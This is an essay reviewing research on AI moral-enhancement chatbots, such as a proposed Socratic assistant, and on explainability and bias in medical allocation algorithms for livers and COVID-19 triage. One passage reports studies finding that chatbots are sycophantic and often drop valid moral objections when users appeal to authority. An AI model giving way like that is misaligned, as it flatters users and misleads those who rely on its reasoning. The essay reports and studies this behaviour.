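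Their argument about loss of skill is more worrying. Like Lara and Deckers, they expect moral judgement to weaken without practice, but they add that if people lost it, nobody could tell when the machine was wrong. They argue by analogy with other skills, but the loss wouldn't have to be large for the argument to hold. The natural reply is that a machine that makes people argue gives them practice. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* offers a similar defence against the objection that technology makes moral improvement less praiseworthy. If a tool helps people reflect and respond to reasons, the improvement is still largely their own. Both replies depend on users reasoning for themselves, and someone who can quickly get a verdict from another chatbot may not bother.

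In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) thinks chatbots offer too little resistance. Good friends and teachers sometimes disapprove of people's ideas, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly affirms them. SocrAI is a good answer to this in principle, since it is designed to find fault with arguments. Richter also warns that chatbots have ethical assumptions that users can't see, and cites evidence that recent ChatGPT models tend to give utilitarian answers. Questions can contain such assumptions as easily as answers can. Letting users ask why the assistant raised a point would help, provided the explanation was accurate.

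People may lack motivation rather than better reasoning. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that an adviser improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, instead of merely telling them how to act. Lara would reply that people are more attached to conclusions they have reached themselves. Both views are plausible, and each could be true of different people.

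### Do chatbots change people's minds?

In *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, Berber (2025) holds that any method of moral enhancement should eventually lead to better behaviour, even if it works by improving people's reasoning. Most experiments measure something easier, such as whether people like the advice or change their minds.

Richter reports that Dillion and colleagues found that people perceive chatbots as more trustworthy than human ethics experts. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared a language model with a human adviser in matched chats about decisions that affect other people. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when their choices had real stakes. High ratings are therefore poor evidence of moral improvement. The result also suggests that chatbots may influence conduct less than their critics fear.

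Judgements about hypothetical cases seem easier to shift. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the dilemma of sacrificing one life to save five. Participants saw advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice swayed people whether or not it came with an argument, so at least some of its influence did not depend on reasons. This complicates Rodríguez-López and Rueda's view that people are fully autonomous in following advice when they understand the reasons for it.

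*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports an experiment in which younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley dilemma. After a language model argued against their answers, 32% reversed their judgement about switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and 37% reversed their judgement about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The experiment did not test counterarguments from humans, which might have been as persuasive. The model also opposed whichever answer a participant gave, so the reversals show that its arguments were persuasive but not whether they were good.

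Two other experiments from 2026 retested participants after a delay. The first study in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) recruited 160 people and analysed data from 124. Participants judged a set of dilemmas alone, and a week later discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one favouring moral rules and the other the best overall consequences. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers concluded that such chatbots reshape their users' morality.

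*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 participants, with an average age of 23. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant rated an action's immorality above the middle of the scale, and for strictness when the rating was below it. Participants also talked to a neutral chatbot, which helps separate the effect of persuasion from the tendency of high and low ratings to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. The study reports lasting changes, with follow-up data from 47 people. The sample is small, but the result weakens Neira Castro's argument from reversibility, because switching off a chatbot does not undo the changes it has made to people's opinions.

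Lara could fairly object that researchers instructed these chatbots to persuade, which SocrAI must not do. But SocrAI would supply counterarguments too. Most of these experiments would not show whether a user changed her mind because she had thought harder or because she had given in.

### Do people reason better?

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results. After discussing the ethics of technology design in groups that included AI agents, participants scored higher on ethical awareness (d = 1.43) and ethical reasoning (d = 1.28). Here d is the improvement in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants particularly credited exercises in which they identified the people a design might affect and wrote reviews.

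These figures compare the same people before and after, so they don't separate the effect of the AI agents from that of the discussion. One participant said that "just having the chance to discuss ethics" raised their awareness. The result also fits Volkman and Gabriels's proposal for a panel of mentors at least as well as Lara's proposal for a single questioner.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) is closer to SocrAI in form, though it concerns decisions in general. Its researchers compared two chatbots that help people reflect by asking questions. One kept a profile of the user's thinking and used it to choose the next question. The comparison can show whether the profile helps, but not whether questioning people works better than advising them, because both chatbots asked questions.

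A fair test of Lara's idea would randomly assign people to a Socratic chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a human teacher, and later give them new moral problems to solve alone, but none of these experiments does that.

### From fixed rules to changeable opinions

Lara and Deckers claimed in 2019 that computers rely on parameters fixed in advance. This is still true of language models in the narrow sense that their parameters normally stay the same after training, but those parameters are not a list of morally relevant facts. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), four major chatbots judged everyday conflicts and made inferences about the feelings and motives of the people involved.

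*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found a newer, nearly opposite problem: models often reversed their moral judgements in response to appeals to authority. If Ana said that a professor of ethics had approved her letter, the assistant might drop a good objection. A Socratic assistant has to be open to argument without giving in too easily.

By default, today's chatbots also behave quite differently from SocrAI. The four studied in *Implicit Humanization* gave verdicts when asked, in a human-like style.

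No published evidence shows that the Granada team or anyone else has built or tested SocrAI. Rodríguez-López and Rueda called it a theoretical model not yet in use, and two years later Berber knew of no tool made specifically for moral enhancement. Neira Castro says some artificial moral assistants are already in development and use, but he cites Lara and Deckers, who report no working assistant of their own.

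A rough version would now be fairly easy to make. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a persuasive chatbot set up with written instructions and a fixed sequence of steps. The same method could produce one that only asks questions, though it would lack the sensors and virtual reality that Lara had in mind.

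## AI in healthcare: allocating livers and triaging COVID-19 patients

*"Just" accuracy?*, the main paper on AI that Rodríguez-Arias has co-written, has six authors, with Rueda first and Rodríguez-Arias last. Its central example is the allocation of livers for transplant. A second paper, with eleven authors, deals with bias in AI systems built during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### London's case for accuracy

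Rueda and colleagues were replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that a medical AI's accuracy matters more than its explainability, meaning how well people can understand how and why it produced an output. The two can conflict because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. A neural network adjusts a very large number of internal settings as it learns from past cases, and even its designers often can't say why it gave a patient a particular score.

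London points out that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises people's moods. They used both drugs because there was good evidence that they worked. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by relying on plausible theories. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies because they wrongly believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from coming back. London therefore wants regulators to test each AI system on the specific task it will perform, without requiring that anyone be able to explain how it works. He thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate systems would lead to avoidable deaths.

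This is convincing for most of medicine. If a system finds more tumours than a radiologist and raises fewer false alarms, few patients would give up that accuracy for an explanation. Rueda and colleagues limit their reply to scarce resources such as livers. Giving a liver to one patient means another can't have it, which isn't true of aspirin.

### Fair results and fair procedures

Outcome-oriented justice depends on the results of a distribution, such as lives or years of life saved. Accuracy matters here because better predictions let doctors save more lives with the same number of organs. Procedural fairness depends on how the distribution was decided, and Rueda and colleagues argue that it requires explanations.

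One reason is accountability. Refusing someone an organ may lead to their death, and it is hard to establish who is responsible if nobody can trace how the decision was made. Another is bias, because doctors and patients cannot check whether an opaque model relied on something irrelevant, such as where a patient lives. Tracing decisions and checking for bias both require transparency, meaning access to the data, the variables and the relations between them. The authors value transparency mainly for what it makes possible, and accept that it can go too far, for instance by exposing patients' private information.

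Suppose 200 people need a liver and only 100 livers are available. If the hospital uses an opaque model to choose the recipients, 88 of them are alive five years later, compared with 85 if it uses a slightly less accurate model that doctors can explain. Marta ranks 101st under the opaque model and asks why. The hospital can tell her only that the model predicted other people would benefit more. The explainable model might have ranked her no higher, but the hospital could have told her which test results counted against her, and she could have pointed out a mistake in one of them.

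London could reply that three more people would die so that Marta could have an explanation. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters, but they would ask how the opaque model saved those three people. Perhaps patients who live far from the hospital miss more check-ups and lose their transplants sooner. The hospital never entered Marta's address, but the long gaps between her blood tests gave the model much the same information. Even if the prediction is correct, many people would think it an unfair reason to refuse her a liver.

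The authors would rather developers try to maximise both accuracy and explainability than choose between them. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "culmination outcomes", which are only the final results, and "comprehensive outcomes", which also include the process that produced them. They acknowledge that accuracy and explainability need not conflict, and cite medical systems using capsule networks, a type of neural network, that achieved satisfactory levels of both. This is sensible advice for developers, but it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do when the more accurate model is still opaque.

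### From three blood tests to a neural network

For about two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die soon without a new liver. Doctors usually estimate this risk with the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which they calculate from blood measurements of creatinine, bilirubin and clotting.

MELD does not account for the donor. Rueda and colleagues explain that this has become a problem as surgeons have begun to use livers in worse condition. A patient with a good prognosis who receives a poor liver will probably need another transplant, while a patient with a poor prognosis who receives an excellent liver is likely to die with an organ that could have kept someone else alive for longer.

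The United Kingdom therefore adopted the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient. The authors don't count it as AI proper. Experts can still work out how much weight each variable has, although 28 variables are harder to follow than three.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to match donors and recipients. These can detect more complicated relationships, such as when a donor's age matters much more for some recipients than for others. The authors cite studies in which such models predicted survival better than the simpler formulas, but the models cannot show how much each variable contributed. Even if gender, ethnicity, occupation and address are left out, a combination of clinical variables may carry the same information. The authors fear that unexplained refusals could reduce trust in the whole transplant system, which depends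 on people's willingness to donate.

### The five recommendations

The paper allows that opaque systems may be acceptable in some circumstances, and makes five recommendations for deciding when. It does not call for a ban on them, although according to its subtitle procedural fairness "demands" explainability.

The first is to monitor public preferences. Rueda and colleagues cite a study by Nussberger and colleagues, which found that people value both accuracy and explainability but tend to choose accuracy when the two conflict in allocating scarce medical treatment. They also cite two citizens' juries, in which most members preferred accuracy for kidney transplants but explainability in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues rightly say that a referendum can't settle an ethical dispute. But their claim that opacity endangers public trust is partly empirical, and these results count against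 it.

They also recommend considering how scarce the treatment is. An opaque model is less troubling if it only decides the order in which patients get a treatment they will all receive, as when there are three livers and three compatible patients. The distinction is fair but will rarely help with livers, because health systems usually have too few.

Their third recommendation is to distinguish predictions from decisions. Staff can depart from the algorithm's advice, and can explain their decision even if they can't explain the prediction. This works only if someone has the authority and the time to disagree with the score.

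Fourth, hospitals should give patients who want one an institutional explanation of why the hospital adopted the system, what its developers did to avoid bias, and which ethical criteria guided the distribution. Finally, health systems should consider the alternatives, including what they would lose by not using AI, and account for the financial cost and environmental impact of using it.

The fourth recommendation concedes much to London, since a hospital could follow it without anyone understanding how the model reached a particular result. The authors say it only partially satisfies the value of explainability. Their disagreement with London is therefore narrower than it first appears, and is about what Marta should be able to find out about her own case.

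### Are good reasons and a right of appeal enough?

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) responds mainly to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks that institutions owe people an explanation when an algorithm affects their vital interests. Da Silva agrees that institutions owe people reasons, but argues that those reasons need not describe how the algorithm works internally. Regulators can test a system, health services can publish their grounds for using it, and patients can challenge the result.

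The dispute turns partly on a standard called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for rationing healthcare. Its four conditions, as Heinrichs (2023) sets them out in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, are:

- Institutions publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant.
- People can challenge decisions, and institutions can revise them.
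- Someone makes sure that the other conditions are met.

Rueda and colleagues think this standard supports explainable AI. Da Silva thinks opaque AI can meet it, even when a health service uses the AI for rationing.

He also doubts that explanation tools do much good. Many of them use a second, simpler model to approximate the original, which creates another opportunity for error. He cites research suggesting that explanations can make clinicians more likely to follow bad advice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues, however, that even approximate explanations can improve people's understanding of how a system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

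Da Silva's argument works better for the decision to adopt a model than for the decision to refuse a particular patient. Marta may have a right of appeal, but it is of little use if she doesn't know what to dispute and the appeal panel can't tell whether her distance from the hospital mattered. Da Silva also defends lower-risk tools most confidently, and allocating livers is not low-risk.

As a compromise, the panel could change one detail of Marta's record at a time, such as the dates of her blood tests, and see whether her rank changed. This wouldn't reveal everything about the model, since several details might matter only in combination, but it could answer her question without anyone understanding the whole network. The hospital would have to give independent people access to the model, which is a more modest demand than explainability.

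Explanations can also fail to reveal unfairness. Heinrichs discusses an American policy for allocating kidneys that aimed to maximise quality-adjusted years of life. It did not use ethnicity, but it gave weight to tissue matching, and because most donors were white, people of colour received fewer transplants. Anyone could understand this policy, but someone still had to measure its effects on each group. Heinrichs recommends measuring such effects routinely for allocation criteria, and hospitals could do the same for an opaque model.

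### The trouble with Britain's liver score

The Transplant Benefit Score is a real case on which to test these arguments, although it isn't a neural network. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives its aims as increasing the years of life gained from transplants and reducing deaths on the waiting list. The score is a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant.

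In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that the calculation counts only the first five years of survival. The developers chose this limit because longer follow-up data were not readily available. For example, a 30-year-old might live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old might live one year without and 15 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 more years and the older one 14. If only the first five years count, those gains become two years and four, so the older patient gets the liver.

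A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who had found out about the score by accident. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. There was no appeals process, and her doctors couldn't override the score.

The NHS denied that younger patients could not get a liver through the score. It said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one that way over three years, and that another 285 had received livers in other ways. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced, though they suspect this is because it assesses need better or works nationally.

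The score also put patients with cancer at a disadvantage. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with liver disease and found that adding cancer made them less likely to be offered a liver, because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without one. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score, and they were 58% more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated. The NHS revised the score in 2022 to correct this.

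These failures are evidence against relying on explainable models alone. The score used ordinary regression formulas, but the cancer problem was hard to see in them, and researchers demonstrated it by simulating patients. The failures are also evidence against relying on institutions alone, since officials consulted patients and then kept the five-year limit. Meredith recognised the age bias only when she found a web app, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that let her calculate scores herself. The case therefore seems stronger for letting outsiders test an algorithm than for requiring a particular type of model. By the end of 2025 the NHS had finished a review of the scheme and was preparing to implement the results, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

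*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025) considers whether algorithms should be allowed to predict patients' behaviour, which could include whether they will take their medication or drink alcohol. The main advantage would be to get more benefit from each liver. With an explainable model, Marta could learn that she ranked low because she was likely to drink. She could then object to losing a liver over something she hadn't done, but the explanation wouldn't settle whether the prediction should count.

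The European Society for Organ Transplantation has also called for ethical guidance specific to transplantation, in a position paper by Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. This fits the Granada paper's approach, since general principles for medical AI give little guidance on competing claims to one organ. An opaque model raises fewer problems when it helps Marta decide whether to accept a liver than when it determines whether she is offered one, because in the first case she can consider the model's record and make up her own mind.

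### Bias in COVID-19 triage

Rodríguez-Arias and Rueda also worked on a project about bias in COVID-19 algorithms. The philosopher Ángel Puyol led it from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, with a grant of about $84,000 from the BBVA Foundation. The project aimed to produce a protocol for ethical audits of two kinds of algorithm, according to Pandemic PACT's *Detection and elimination of biases in triage and localization algorithms for COVID-19*. One kind helped hospitals decide whom to admit to intensive care, and the other used mobile phone locations to estimate how far the virus had spread in an area.

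The project's summary describes two ways bias can enter. The data may be incomplete, for example with less information about women than men, or too little about some minorities. Or the data may accurately record unfair decisions. Suppose doctors refused to admit elderly patients to intensive care because they thought them unlikely to survive, and many then died, partly because they hadn't received that care. A model trained on these records could estimate a low chance of survival for elderly patients and recommend refusing them too, and collecting more records from the same hospital wouldn't correct this.

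*Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, 2022) is a scoping review, a survey of existing research. The reviewers looked for publications from March 2020 to April 2021 that mentioned bias in algorithms for contact tracing, triage or predicting patients' risk. They found 1,054 articles and included 20. Rodríguez-Arias was not a co-author.

Most of the biases concerned how people had collected and managed data. The reviewers also warned that using local data to build international systems could increase bias, because the epidemic differed from place to place. None of the 20 articles specifically addressed gender bias. Because the review covered so few articles, all from the first 14 months of the pandemic, it is better evidence of which biases researchers had noticed than of how common each one was in hospitals.

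The reviewers thought researchers were still underestimating the social determinants of health, which are the conditions in which people live and work, such as income and housing. *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems* (2023), by Manuel, Delgado and colleagues, including Rodríguez-Arias, Rueda and Puyol, develops this point. They concentrate on non-racial biases, which they think have received less attention, and conclude that existing laws and strategies against bias don't adequately account for social determinants.

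A model can disadvantage poor people without making a mistake. A cleaner with untreated diabetes who shares a crowded flat may be less likely to survive COVID-19 than a healthy lawyer of the same age. If the hospital gives beds to the patients most likely to survive, an accurate model will rank her lower, and her poverty will have harmed her twice. Better data would make the prediction more precise but would not remove this disadvantage. Rueda and colleagues similarly say in the liver paper that maximising accuracy in predicting benefits is not morally neutral.

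Manuel and colleagues recommend involving people from a wider range of professions in developing AI. This could help, because a social worker might see at once why the cleaner's diabetes was untreated. But the team would still have to decide whether to give her a bed ahead of someone with a better chance of survival, and people from different professions may disagree about that as much as anyone else.

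### Surveys of attitudes to technology

Rodríguez-Arias has also helped study what people think of new medical technology. The University of Granada lists two such papers under 2023. One is the survey of Spanish rehabilitation professionals' attitudes to brain–computer interfaces. The other uses a discrete choice experiment to examine public preferences about sharing digital health data in 12 European countries. Participants in such experiments choose between options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers infer from the choices how much each difference matters. The method is good for studying trade-offs like the one between accuracy and explainability, because people asked about each separately can say that they want both.

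He does not appear to have published anything further on AI in 2025 or 2026, or to have taken a public position on superintelligence or on Lara's Socratic assistant.
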